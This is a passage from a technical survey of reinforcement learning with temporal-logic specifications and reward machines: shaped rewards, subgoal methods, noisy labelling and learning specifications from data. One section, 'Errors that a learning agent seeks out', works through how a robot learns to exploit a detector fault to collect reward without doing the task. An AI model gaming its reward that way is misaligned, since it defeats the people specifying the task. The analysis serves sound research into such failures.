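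Suppose no distance in the office exceeds 11 m, so C can be 10, and let L be 0. A run without coffee then gets between −50 and −30, a run with coffee but no delivery gets between −30 and −10, and a completed run gets more than 0. The robot gains nothing by going back to the coffee machine, because the monitor never returns to an earlier state and the robot gets one reward for the whole run.

This shaping never reverses the order of two runs, so it preserves the optimal policy in a deterministic environment. When outcomes are random, it can favor a policy that completes the task less often. Suppose one policy delivers the coffee on half its runs, for a reward of 0.4, and never gets within 6 m of the machine on the other half, for a reward of −45. Its average reward is −22.3. Another policy always fetches the coffee but stops 2 m from the office, for an average of −21. The second policy scores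 higher although it never delivers the coffee. Jothimurugan and colleagues claim only that the shaping worked well in their experiments with random environments.

In those experiments, a simulated robot with limited fuel moved in a plane and had 40 steps to visit up to five places in order while avoiding an obstacle. SPECTRL's success rate came close to 100% in every training run on five of the seven specifications, and in four runs out of five on the two longest. Li and colleagues' method and a method for constrained tasks did poorly on the three specifications with the most stages. These tasks require memory, which neither method's policies had, so more training would not have helped. A more informative comparison removed only the shaping, so the agent could learn only if it completed the task by chance.

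A single reward for a whole run suits the random-search algorithm in these experiments, but many common algorithms are designed for a reward at each step. *DistSPECTRL* (2022), which extends the language to several agents, spreads the reward over the steps while preserving how the runs rank.

### Subtasks as edges of a graph

Shaped rewards don't help with choices whose consequences come later. Suppose the robot can get coffee in the lobby or the kitchen. The lobby is easier to reach, but the door from there to the office usually jams. Getting coffee at either place completes the same stage and earns the same credit, so the robot may learn to go to the lobby and then get stuck there. In their 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues call this myopic learning.

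Their 2021 method, DiRL, plans the route explicitly. It turns the specification into a graph whose vertices are regions to reach and whose edges are subtasks. In the example, edges run from the start to the lobby and the kitchen, and from each of those to the office. An "ensuring" clause restricts every edge in the part of the task it covers, so the robot must avoid decorations both on the way to the lobby or kitchen and from there to the office. The number of vertices grows only in proportion to the length of the specification.

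DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge and estimates its probability of success P by running it. The best route has the highest product of these probabilities. Giving each edge a cost of −log P turns the product into a sum, so Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, can search for it. In the example, the search might go as follows:

1. DiRL trains policies for reaching the lobby and the kitchen. They succeed 95% and 80% of the time, for costs of 0.05 and 0.22.
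2. The lobby is nearest, so DiRL trains a policy from there to the office. It succeeds 30% of the time, which brings the cost of the whole route to 1.26.
3. The kitchen, at 0.22, is now nearer than the office. DiRL trains a policy from the kitchen to the office, which succeeds 90% of the time, for a total cost of 0.33.
4. The office is now the nearest unprocessed vertex, so the search ends with the route through the kitchen. Its probability of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, against 28.5% through the lobby.

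If the robot had reached the kitchen only 20% of the time, giving that edge a weight of 1.61, the search would have ended before training the policy from the kitchen to the office. Training edges only when the search requires them also determines where each policy starts. The policy for the second leg trains from the positions where the first leg's policy leaves the robot.

This requires a simulator that can restart from any state it has already reached. A physical robot would have to get to the kitchen before each practice run that starts there.

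DiRL does not guarantee the best policy. Dijkstra's algorithm assumes fixed edge weights, but here an edge's weight depends on the route that leads to it. Each edge policy is also trained without regard to what comes after its region, a fault shared by HRM's options. Finally, DiRL uses a single fixed route, although the best next region may depend on the robot's position.

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL in a 16-room building, with five specifications that chained together more and more choices between rooms. QRM, HRM, the SPECTRL monitor and the other alternatives learned none of the specifications after the second. DiRL learned all five, and the number of steps it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in its graph. It also did better than the alternatives on a simulated robot arm that had to approach a block, grip it, lift it and carry it to a target. All but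 one of the alternatives had to discover the good routes by trial and error. The exception also planned over DiRL's graph, but trained each edge many times.

### One policy for many formulas

SPECTRL and DiRL each train for one specification. A specification-conditioned policy instead receives the specification as an input along with the state. It is trained on many specifications, and a zero-shot test measures whether it can carry out a new one without further training. The new specification can combine the propositions from training in new ways, but it cannot introduce new propositions.

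Such a policy needs to know which part of its task remains. LTL2Action, which Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses formula progression, a technique from Bacchus and Kabanza's work on planning. After each step, progression rewrites the formula into one that the rest of the run has to satisfy. Writing φ′ for the result of rewriting φ, the rules are:

- A proposition becomes true or false, depending on the current labels.
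- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ.
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)).

"Not", "and" and "or" stay in place while the rules rewrite their parts. When the robot reaches the coffee machine, F(coffee ∧ F office) becomes F office ∨ F(coffee ∧ F office). The second half implies the first, so this simplifies to F office. The whole errand develops as follows:

| Labels read | What remains |
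|---|---|
| nothing yet | F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration |
| { } | F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration |
| {coffee} | F office ∧ G ¬decoration |
| {office} | G ¬decoration |
| {decoration}, at any point | false |

The remaining formula serves the same purpose as an automaton state. LTL2Action passes this formula's syntax tree to a graph neural network, which processes nodes and the links between them, and the policy acts on the network's output. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) consider the main drawback to be that the policy must learn what the temporal operators mean.

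An automaton shows which labels lead to which stage of a task. DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) converts a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and searches for paths from the automaton's current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. Each path gives a sequence of subgoals, with labels to reach and labels to avoid at each stage. The policy takes an encoding of the whole sequence as input. If there are several paths, the agent follows the one with the highest estimated return, and it chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

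In RAD-embeddings, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2024) first train a network to turn combinations of deterministic finite automata into vectors, called embeddings, and then train a policy that takes these vectors as input. The method cannot handle tasks like patrolling forever, because its automata read only finite traces.

### One subgoal at a time

A policy trained on sequences up to a certain length may fail on longer ones. GenZ-LTL, the method introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), also extracts subgoals from a Büchi automaton, but it avoids this problem by showing the policy only the current subgoal. The policy can then treat a formula with twelve stages as twelve short tasks like those it was trained on.

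The number of possible subgoals can still be very large. With 12 propositions, the labels at any step can form 4,096 sets, and a subgoal has to specify which of these to avoid. GenZ-LTL reduces the number of subgoals by discarding the propositions' names. If the robot has one distance sensor for green regions and an identical one for blue regions, the policy only needs the readings separated into those for the target and those for the regions it must avoid. The method merges all the readings for forbidden regions by keeping the shortest distance in each direction. "Reach blue, avoid green" and "reach green, avoid blue" then become the same problem. This works only if the robot senses every kind of region in the same way.

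GenZ-LTL also handles prohibitions differently. The other methods typically give a positive reward for success and a negative one for failure, so the agent may risk a violation to finish sooner. GenZ-LTL learns a second value function, which estimates the worst violation still to come, and maximises the reward for reaching the subgoal subject to that estimate showing no violation. In states where a violation is unavoidable, it tries to make the violation as small as possible. Guo and colleagues call this a hard constraint, but it is only as reliable as the learned estimate.

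A requirement such as G ¬decoration must still hold when the robot moves from one subgoal to the next. In the automaton, breaking a decoration leads to failure from every state, so *decoration* is among the labels to avoid at every stage. With ¬decoration U coffee, the robot must avoid that label only until it has coffee. Progression also preserves the requirement, because the clause G ¬decoration stays in the formula until the robot violates it.

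Yet completing one subgoal safely can make the next impossible to complete safely. Suppose the robot must fetch coffee, then keep off a certain rug until it reaches the office. The nearest coffee machine is in an alcove, and the only way in or out is across the rug. The robot may cross the rug before it has coffee, so a policy given only "reach coffee" sends it to this machine. The robot must then break the rule or stay in the alcove forever. A policy given both subgoals could learn to choose another machine.

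Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method is short-sighted and may fail on formulas that the robot could have satisfied. To escape one kind of dead end, the robot tries an alternative if it has not reached its subgoal after somewhat longer than any subgoal took at the end of training. They tested this on a task of reaching either magenta or a place that was both blue and green, in layouts where blue and green never overlapped. GenZ-LTL eventually switched to magenta, while the other methods tended to get stuck. Switching would not help the robot in the alcove, because every route to the office crosses the rug.

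GenZ-LTL's short-sightedness can make it slower. On four formulas taken from the DeepLTL paper, a simulated robot moving among coloured regions succeeded 99% of the time with GenZ-LTL and 91% with DeepLTL. But its successful runs averaged 255 steps with GenZ-LTL and 220 with DeepLTL, which can take the next region into account when planning its approach to the current one. On four more complex formulas, GenZ-LTL was both more reliable (98% success against 87%) and faster (409 steps against 505). DeepLTL's speed advantage seems to depend on having seen similar sequences in training.

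### Subgoals that combine several propositions

In a real office, several propositions are often true at once. Suppose the robot makes progress when *coffee* is true and *decoration* is false, whether or not a visitor is present or music is playing. Four sets of labels meet this condition, and DeepLTL treats them as separate goals. Giuri and colleagues replace the four sets with the formula coffee ∧ ¬decoration. One network encodes the structure of each formula, and another encodes the sequence of formulas. Finding the shortest formula for a collection of sets is computationally intractable in general, so the method picks the shortest match from a prepared list of simple forms.

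They tested this on a chessboard, where the agent moves as a king and a proposition such as *queen* is true on every square that the black queen occupies or attacks. The new method did better than DeepLTL on six of the seven groups of finite tasks, but most of the gains were small, and the largest was from 68.8% to 82.6%. On two of the three groups of endless tasks, the gains were much larger, from 40.0% to 86.0% and from 35.7% to 76.7%.

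Each average comes from five training runs, and the results varied widely between runs. The 40.0% has a standard deviation of 49.0 points, which two runs at 100% and three at 0% would give. The 86.0% has a standard deviation of 28.0 points, which is consistent with four runs at 100% and one at 30%. The new representation may therefore mainly make training less likely to fail completely.

Boolean task algebra, which Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman proposed in 2020, combines learned value functions directly. For "coffee or tea", the agent takes the larger of the two values. For "coffee and tea", it takes the smaller, but this requires a separate value for each place where the run could end. With ordinary value functions, if there is coffee two steps to the left and tea two steps to the right, both values are high even if no square has both. With separate values, only a place with both drinks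 has a high value for both tasks, so the agent heads there. The method needs no further training for a new combination, but its guarantees rely on restrictive assumptions, including that the tasks differ only in which end states are desirable. It also does not handle the order of subgoals, which still has to come from an automaton. Guo and colleagues suggest adding Boolean task algebra to GenZ-LTL in future work.

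### Success rates on unseen formulas

Researchers had mostly tested these methods in a few environments of their own choosing. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) provides a common benchmark with 19 environment variants. In the letter world, an agent moves around a grid on which letters appear at random. In the zone world, a robot moves among coloured regions, and in the arm world, a seven-joint robot arm reaches for coloured regions in space. The table gives success rates for formulas like those in training ("familiar") and for formulas unlike them ("new"), averaged over five training runs with 100 tests each.

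| Environment | Formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | RAD-embeddings | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | familiar | 59% | 76% | 91% | 83% | 98% |
| Letter | new | 1% | 66% | 79% | 70% | 94% |
| Zone | familiar | 58% | 85% | 92% | 84% | 98% |
| Zone | new | 4% | 63% | 69% | 71% | 96% |
| Arm | familiar | 37% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Arm | new | 0% | 82% | 75% | 95% | 100% |

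GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method by Qiu and colleagues, searches the automaton for a promising sequence of subgoals and passes them to a policy that can reach individual propositions. All the methods that use automata kept most of their success rate on new formulas, while LTL2Action, the only method that has to learn the meaning of temporal operators from scratch, almost never succeeded on them.

GenZ-LTL's lead calls for some caution because the same group created the method and the benchmark. The benchmark also separates what the robot senses about each proposition from everything else it senses, and GenZ-LTL relies on this separation to discard the propositions' names. DeepLTL and the others have no such step. Guo and colleagues used the original code for all the methods but adjusted some settings. An independent comparison in environments without this separation would be more convincing.

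Prohibitions were hardest to obey in tasks without an end. In the letter world, when the agent had to keep returning to several letters while never touching certain others, it violated the prohibition on 56% of runs with GCRL-LTL, 37% with DeepLTL and 3% with GenZ-LTL. These percentages depend on the length of the runs. In the 2025 experiments, runs were ten times as long as in training, and a robot in the zone world touched a forbidden region on 7% of them with GenZ-LTL. If the risk per step stayed constant, it would do so on about 52% of runs ten times as long as these.

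Guo and colleagues also gave copies of single-robot policies to teams of robots. GenZ-LTL succeeded on 69% to 80% of the finite team tasks, while GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL succeeded on 44% to 63%. Some team tasks are impossible for all three methods because the robots can't tell each other when to wait.

The environments leave out some difficulties of practical use. The arm never has to grip anything, and each proposition corresponds to a coloured region or a letter that the simulator labels without error. The policies also can't follow a formula containing a proposition they weren't trained on, and Guo and colleagues list adapting to new propositions as an open problem.

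## Connecting propositions to the world

Outside a simulator, the labelling function must work from the robot's sensor data, and a formula constrains only the labels that function produces. If the function doesn't label a vase in the camera image as a decoration, a run in which the robot breaks the vase still satisfies G ¬decoration.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a detector for "coffee delivered" gives a false positive on 1% of steps, and its errors are independent. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. A machine that moves to "Done" on this proposition never leaves that state, so one false positive is enough to end the task without any coffee. To keep the chance of a false finish below 5% over 1,000 steps, the false-positive rate has to be at most about 0.005%.

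An engineer could instead require the detector to fire on two consecutive steps, which lowers the chance of a false finish to about 9%. But this works only if the errors are independent, and a smear on the lens that looks like a cup will still be there at the next step.

The consequences of missing an event depend on the event. If the detector misses the coffee, the robot loses some time but can go back to the machine, whereas if it misses a broken decoration, the automaton never records the violation.

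Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, measured how quickly errors accumulate on an 8×8 grid with six coloured shapes. They took correct labels and flipped each one with a fixed probability. When the task was to visit all six shapes in a certain order of colours, flipping 0.5% of the labels put the reward machine in a wrong state in 15% of episodes. This rose to 46% of episodes when they flipped 2% of the labels, and to 75% when they flipped 5%.

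### Tracking a hidden machine state

An agent that can't trust its labels doesn't know which state its reward machine is in. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen et al., 2022) models this problem as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent's observations may not reveal the full state. The state is the pair ⟨s, u⟩ from the product MDP, and a correct labelling function still determines the rewards and the changes in u. The agent sees all or part of s, but never u.

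Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that giving the agent a detector doesn't change the optimal policy. The detector's output is a function of observations the agent already has, so the most it can do is make learning easier. Hiding the correct labels doesn't change the optimal policy either, if the agent sees the whole environment state. If part of the state is hidden, the labels could reveal it, so the agent may do worse without them.

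The two papers compare three ways of estimating the machine state:

- **Thresholding** counts a proposition as true if the detector gives it a probability of at least 50%, and runs the machine on the result.
- **Independent belief updating** keeps a probability b(u) for each machine state. The new b(u) is the sum of b(u′) × Pr(σ) over every earlier state u′ and set of labels σ that lead to u.
- **Direct prediction** trains a neural network on whole histories, each marked with the true machine state, and uses its output as the estimate.

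In their mining example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably distinguish gold from pyrite, which is worthless. One pyrite square looks like gold with probability 0.6. Thresholding rounds this probability up to 1, so the robot digs there and goes straight to the depot with nothing of value.

Another square looks like gold with probability 0.3. With independent beliefs, the robot's estimate that it has gold rises to 0.51 after two digs there and to 1 − 0.7^k after k digs, which is about 0.97 for ten. The correct estimate stays at 0.3, because either every dig at that square yields gold or none does. Because its own estimate keeps rising, the robot digs in the same place repeatedly. The third method in this example, a hand-made correction, updates the estimate only on the first dig at each square, so the robot digs at several different squares.

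Li and colleagues also tested the methods in three larger environments. In the first, a car fetches a package through a junction with a traffic light that it can't see when reversing. In the second, a robot must finish three kitchen chores, each with a one-in-three chance of already being done. In the third, a robot must touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. The table describes the behaviour they observed in 2024.

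| Environment | Thresholding | Independent beliefs | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | digs up pyrite and leaves | digs repeatedly at the same squares | digs at several squares |
| Traffic light | reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | does the chores | stays outside the kitchen | does the chores |
| Coloured pillars | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

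The light is red less than half the time, so thresholding always labels a blind crossing as legal. In the kitchen task, if beliefs at each step are treated as independent, every step outside the door counts as a new one-in-three chance that the dishes are clean. After ten steps the estimate is 1 − (2/3)^10, or 98%, and the robot sees no reason to go in. Thresholding does well here by luck, because it rounds one in three down to "not done". This is often wrong, but it sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can see what needs doing.

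In the 2022 experiments, thresholding failed completely on the traffic task, as did independent beliefs on the kitchen task. Direct prediction did about as well on both as an agent that knew the true machine state. A recurrent network that received no information about the machine performed poorly. Li and colleagues also varied the size of the detector's errors in the mining task. Thresholding tolerated small errors but failed as soon as the detector's estimate for any square fell on the wrong side of 50%, while independent beliefs did poorly overall.

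Better detectors can't fully fix the first two methods. Suppose the robot has held its cup under a machine that works half the time, then sees that the cup is empty. Its estimated probability of "Has coffee" should drop from 0.5 to 0. But the reward machine has no transition from "Has coffee" back to "No coffee yet", so independent belief updating can't lower the estimate below 0.5, whatever the detector now outputs. Li and colleagues prove that when part of the environment is hidden, only direct prediction can give the correct estimate for every history.

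However, direct prediction needs training data for one particular reward machine. Engineers have to retrain a predictor of the machine state for each new task, whereas they can reuse a coffee detector in any task that involves coffee. The predictor may also be unreliable for transitions that rarely occur in the data.

### Where labels come from

In a simulator, an engineer can write a test such as "the robot's coordinates equal those of the coffee machine". The test needs no training data and makes no errors about the simulator's state, though it may still define "delivered" wrongly. This approach also works wherever else a program can read the relevant facts directly, such as a software agent's logged actions. Krug and Neider object that the labelling function must be general enough for many tasks and specific enough for each one, so engineers must keep extending it. Parac and Ardon describe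 a 2025 method, ARM-FM, in which a language model does this work, but the method needs the environment's source code.

A classifier trained on labelled examples can replace the test for a proposition. Li and colleagues recorded 2,000 episodes of random behaviour in each of the three larger environments, or between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps per environment, and labelled every step with the correct answers from the simulator. For a physical robot, someone would have to label the steps by hand. The classifiers were still unreliable on the propositions that mattered most, such as whether the car had run a red light. More data wouldn't have solved this, because the car can't see the light when it is reversing.

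Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can reduce this work. In 2024, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the colour of the car's square in the traffic environment. Its answers were nearly as useful for estimating the machine state as those of a classifier trained on correct labels. The researchers tested this only on recorded runs, using a simple drawing of a grid.

Parac and Ardon went further and trained policies on labels from Gemma 4, an open-weight model. They asked it about one proposition at a time, then trained a small network to imitate its answers, because querying the large model at every step would be too slow. On the grid of coloured shapes, 99.6% of Gemma's labels were correct. In a simulated scene with a robot arm, a drawer and a window, accuracy varied widely:

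| Proposition | True on | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cube is in the drawer | 17.0% of frames | 99.3% |
| Drawer is unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Window is unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% |
| Drawer is open | 31.9% | 74.6% |
| Window is fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% |

The last figure overstates how well the detector works, because a detector that always output "no" would be right about the window on 63.9% of frames. High accuracy can also mislead when an event is rare. On the grid, 99.4% of the labels for "circle" were correct, but the agent was on a circle in only 4.3% of frames, and about one in nine reports of a circle was false.

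To cope with such errors, Parac and Ardon improve on independent beliefs by accounting for how often the detector errs on each proposition and which labels can occur together. Every object on the grid has both a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" with no shape is probably a mistake. In their worked example, the detector recognises 90% of true propositions and wrongly reports 5% of false ones. The probability that the robot has reached a red object is only about 6% after a report of "red" alone, but rises to about 84% if the detector reports both "red" and "circle".

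They also add states to the reward machine for preconditions, such as having to unlock a drawer before opening it. The table shows how often the trained robot arm succeeded. The last column gives its success rate when the labels were correct.

| Task | Thresholding | Independent beliefs | Improved beliefs | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
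| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

The first two methods used reward machines without the extra states, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from better beliefs. The grid comparison is cleaner because all the methods used the same reward machine. With 2% of labels flipped in the six-shape task, thresholding succeeded on 55% of test episodes, independent beliefs on none and the improved beliefs on 79%. The 53% for closing and locking isn't due to the labels alone, since a different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same labels.

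The method still needs some correct labels. Parac and Ardon estimated the detector's error rates from a set of labelled runs and used the true success rate to choose which version of each policy to keep. Experts also wrote the propositions and machines for these experiments. With 5% of labels flipped, assuming half the true error rate did no harm, but assuming twice the true rate reduced success from 52% to zero.

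The edges of Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines have conditions on the environment's raw variables, such as x ≥ 2 ∧ x < 3. If an engineer writes these conditions, the method needs no labelled data. The conditions replace the labelling function, which is why the method matched QRM.

An algorithm can also learn the conditions from the environment's rewards, along with the rest of the machine. In one variant the engineer supplies a list of possible conditions, and in another only their general form, such as an interval for each variable. Krug and Neider examine in detail one transition that the second variant learned in a continuous version of the office, where the floor is 15 units wide. Its boundaries were wrong by at most about 0.002. But they tested the method only in the office and on a car that drives between two hills, where the variables are positions and speeds. With camera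 images, an interval for each pixel wouldn't define a condition such as "holding coffee".

### Errors that a learning agent seeks out

The delivery example assumed that the detector's 1% error rate came from errors that occur at random, whatever the robot does. Suppose instead that the detector is perfect on 99 of the office's 100 squares but always fires on the remaining one, where sunlight reflects off the floor. A robot that wanders evenly over the floor spends 1% of its time on that square, so a test on its recorded images also gives a false-positive rate of about 1%.

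Suppose the robot learns from a reward of 1 whenever the detector first fires. If the sunlit square is two steps away and a real delivery takes ten, then with γ = 0.99 the discounted return is 0.99 for the false delivery and about 0.91 for the real one. The optimal policy is to walk to the sunlit square, so the detector is wrong on every run. Requiring the detector to fire twice doesn't help, because the robot can stay in the square. Fixing most of the faults doesn't help either. If there were ten such squares and the engineer corrected nine, the average error would fall by 90%, but the robot could still walk to the tenth. Detector errors can therefore lead to specification gaming even when the formula is exactly what the engineer meant.

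The repeated digging in the mining task is a mild version of this problem. Training used correct rewards, so the agent earned nothing for gold that wasn't there, although Li and colleagues describe it as exploiting errors in its own model. Its estimate of the machine state was wrong, which made a useless dig look like progress. With the coloured pillars, correct rewards had the opposite effect. The detectors' outputs were least certain at the edge of a pillar's range, and the robot learned to move closer, where they were reliable.

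Engineers can look for detector errors that a trained policy has learned to exploit by testing the detector on that policy's runs instead of on random ones. In the traffic and kitchen tasks, Li and colleagues kept retraining their detectors on such runs, but this requires correct labels throughout training.

Parac and Ardon's agents learn from rewards based on imperfect labels, so a labelling error could earn them reward. But the label flips were random, and the robot arm, which had a poor detector, learned from recorded data and so couldn't search for images that fooled the detector. Only the agents on the grid explored, and their detector was almost perfect. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about agents that can search for a poor detector's faults.

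## Learning specifications from experience and demonstrations

A program can learn formulas and reward machines from data instead of relying on an engineer to write them. In one version of this problem, an agent receives rewards from an unknown rule and looks for a reward machine that explains them. In the other, a program infers the formula a person has in mind from behaviour the person demonstrates or ranks. This second version involves no rewards, so the program must assume something about how people choose what to demonstrate.

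### Explaining unknown rewards

Suppose the office robot observes labels and rewards but not the reward machine that produces the rewards. Delivering coffee earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. If the robot breaks a decoration, the run continues but the robot can't earn any more reward. The table adds one trace at a time, omitting empty sets of labels, and after each addition shows a smallest reward machine that fits all the traces so far.

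| New trace | Rewards | A smallest machine that fits |
|---|---|---|
| office | 0 | One state, with no rewards |
| coffee, office | 0, 1 | Two states: *coffee* leads from u₀ to u₁, and *office* earns 1 only in u₁ |
| coffee, decoration, office | 0, 0, 0 | Two states: *decoration* also leads from u₁ back to u₀ |
| coffee, decoration, coffee, office | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Three states: *decoration* leads from u₁ to u₂, which the machine never leaves |

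A one-state machine can't fit the second trace, because it would have to give the same reward for *office* as in the first. A two-state machine can still fit the third trace if breaking a decoration only makes the robot lose its coffee. The fourth trace rules this out, since the robot fetched another coffee and still received no reward. A different three-state machine also fits all four traces. In it, *coffee* leads from u₂ to u₀, so the robot needs two coffees after a breakage instead of one. Only a trace with two coffees after a breakage can exclude this machine.

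Xu and colleagues automated this search in 2020 with a constraint solver. For a fixed number of machine states, the solver chooses the next state and reward for each state and set of labels, and records the machine's state after each prefix of an observed trace. The constraints require exactly one next state in each case and rewards that match those observed. The search starts with one state and adds another whenever the constraints have no solution, so the first machine it finds has as few states as possible.

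Meanwhile, the robot uses the current reward machine to learn a policy with QRM. When a run's rewards contradict the machine, the solver adds that trace to the constraints and finds a new machine. The solver never returns to a contradicted machine, and there are only finitely many machines with a given number of states. A robot that keeps exploring therefore eventually settles on a machine that gives the right rewards, though it is impossible to predict how long this will take.

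Other methods use different criteria for choosing a machine and different sources of traces. In 2019 Toro Icarte and colleagues studied environments that the agent can only partly observe. They searched for the machine, within a fixed limit on the number of states, that best predicts which labels can come next. This lets the agent learn a useful memory before it has earned any reward, but the machine may also store information that doesn't affect the reward.

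Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2021) learned state machines with inductive logic programming, which searches for a small set of logical rules that accounts for the examples. The machines' edges carry formulas such as coffee ∧ ¬decoration, so the method needn't list a next state for each of the 1,024 sets that ten propositions can form. It learns which traces reach the goal, fail or remain incomplete, and it provably finds a correct machine after finitely many revisions.

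Finding the smallest automaton consistent with a fixed collection of traces is computationally hard in general. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) avoids this difficulty by letting the learner query a teacher. In a membership query, the learner submits a trace and the teacher says whether it is acceptable. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton and the teacher either confirms it or returns a trace on which it is wrong. The number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the automaton and the length of the counterexamples. Gaon and Brafman applied active learning to reward machines in 2020. But a robot without a teacher has to answer a membership query by producing the trace itself, which may take many attempts or be impossible.

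### Noisy rewards and noisy labels

Suppose each delivery earns a random amount between 0.8 and 1.2. Two identical traces can then have different rewards, so no ordinary reward machine fits both. If the traces differ slightly, the solver may add states to fit the noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025, extended from a 2022 paper) puts a probability distribution on each edge instead of a number. Its solver requires each observed reward to lie within ε of the edge's average, where ε is a known bound on the noise (0.2 in this example). After a contradiction, it first tries to shift the averages, and it changes the transitions only if that fails.

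The method converges in the limit to a machine with the correct average rewards, which is enough to determine the optimal policy. It requires that noise never hide a difference between the average rewards of two edges. If one edge gives rewards between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives rewards between 0 and 1, the interval from 0 to 1 covers both, so the method may not separate them even though their averages are 0.15 and 0.5.

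Corazza and colleagues tested their method on a mining task and a farming task, with ten runs for each method. Xu and colleagues' method timed out on both because it kept trying larger machines. A third method replayed each surprising trace and averaged the rewards. It learned more slowly on the mining task and got stuck on the farming task, waiting for traces that almost never recurred. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

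Prob-IRM, which Parac and colleagues introduced in 2024 and extended in 2026, deals with errors in the labels. It assumes that the engineer knows how reliable each detector is, that the detectors err independently, and that the signals showing whether a run has ended and whether it succeeded are always correct. For each noisy trace, the method samples ten versions of what may have happened. It then uses inductive logic programming to minimise the machine's length plus a penalty for each trace it gets wrong, so the method can treat an odd trace as a detector error. The 2024 version worked only with discrete states, while the 2026 version trains neural networks and also handles continuous states.

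In the main tests, only the detector for the first thing the robot needed was unreliable, or the first two if their order didn't matter. With a detector confidence of 90%, Prob-IRM solved all three office tasks and eventually performed about as well as an agent with a hand-made reward machine. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' method worked well without noise but much worse with it, and a recurrent network never solved the office tasks reliably. At 80% confidence, Prob-IRM could learn to visit three places in order, but its performance dropped sharply with five because error-free examples of success became too rare.

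These confidence figures understate the detectors' accuracy. At 80% confidence, a report of coffee is correct 80% of the time. Because only two of the 108 squares have coffee machines, a detector that is equally accurate on every square must be right about 99.5% of the time to reach that level. The results therefore provide little evidence about detectors that are wrong on one step in five.

Because Prob-IRM can dismiss traces, it is also not guaranteed to converge. Parac and colleagues construct a task, "visit A or B", in which Prob-IRM can alternate forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. They consider this unlikely in practice, because each switch requires exponentially more runs than the last.

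### Learning the labels too

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers a reward machine without being given rewards or labels. The program is given the environment's transition probabilities and an expert's probability of taking each action after each history of states. If two histories end in the same square but the expert acts differently after them, the machine must be in a different state after each. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint, and a solver searches for a labelling of the squares and a set of machine transitions that satisfy all the constraints.

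If the environment has |S| states and each machine has at most u, histories of |S|u² steps are long enough to reveal any difference between the true machine and a candidate. When the two machines run side by side, they and the environment have at most |S|u² joint states, so any longer history visits one of them twice. Cutting out the loop between those visits leaves the environment and both machines in the same final states, so any difference that a longer history reveals also appears in a shorter one.

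For 16 squares and four machine states, this bound is 256 steps, which gives too many histories to list. On a 4×4 grid where the expert patrolled four rooms, nine steps were enough but produced 414 million pairs of histories. Shehab and colleagues reduced this number by asking about the pairs on which the remaining candidates were most evenly split. At a depth of 13 steps, this version needed about 0.3 million pairs and had found the right structure in about 97% of 30 trials.

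"The right structure" here means 36 solutions that differ only in the names of states and labels. The method can discover that four squares belong together, but not that they are the mail room. The expert's behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards uniquely, since the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues changes the rewards without changing the optimal policy. Shehab and colleagues assume exact action probabilities, which a practitioner would have to estimate from a limited number of demonstrations.

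### Inferring a formula from demonstrations

A Bayesian method gives each candidate formula φ a prior probability and updates it with the demonstrations X:

Pr(φ | X) ∝ Pr(X | φ) × Pr(φ)

In 2018, Ankit Shah and colleagues limited the candidate formulas to combinations of three templates: something always holds, something eventually happens, and one thing happens before another. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) also uses three templates, with a likelihood that depends only on the number of clauses in the formula. The reasoning is that a stricter formula allows fewer runs, so each allowed run is more probable. In a synthetic domain and a dinner-table task, the inferred formulas were up to 90% similar to the true ones.

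Now suppose a person demonstrates the coffee errand three times in an office where a rug lies in a far corner. Both of these formulas fit every demonstration:

- F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration
- F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration ∧ G ¬rug

Suppose a person demonstrates coffee delivery three times and avoids a rug each time. The demonstrations fit both a formula that only requires delivering the coffee and a second formula that also forbids crossing the rug. If each extra clause is assumed to halve the number of allowed runs, the three demonstrations favour the second formula by a factor of 2³ = 8, although the person may never have thought about the rug. Only the prior can offset this factor. In a new office where the rug covers the only corridor, the robot can deliver the coffee under the first formula but can't do the task at all under the second.

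Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, take the environment into account. They use the principle of maximum entropy, which assumes nothing about the demonstrator beyond how often they satisfy the formula. Let p be the fraction of n demonstrations that satisfy φ, and q the probability that random actions would satisfy it. If all candidates are equally likely beforehand, the probability of φ is approximately proportional to

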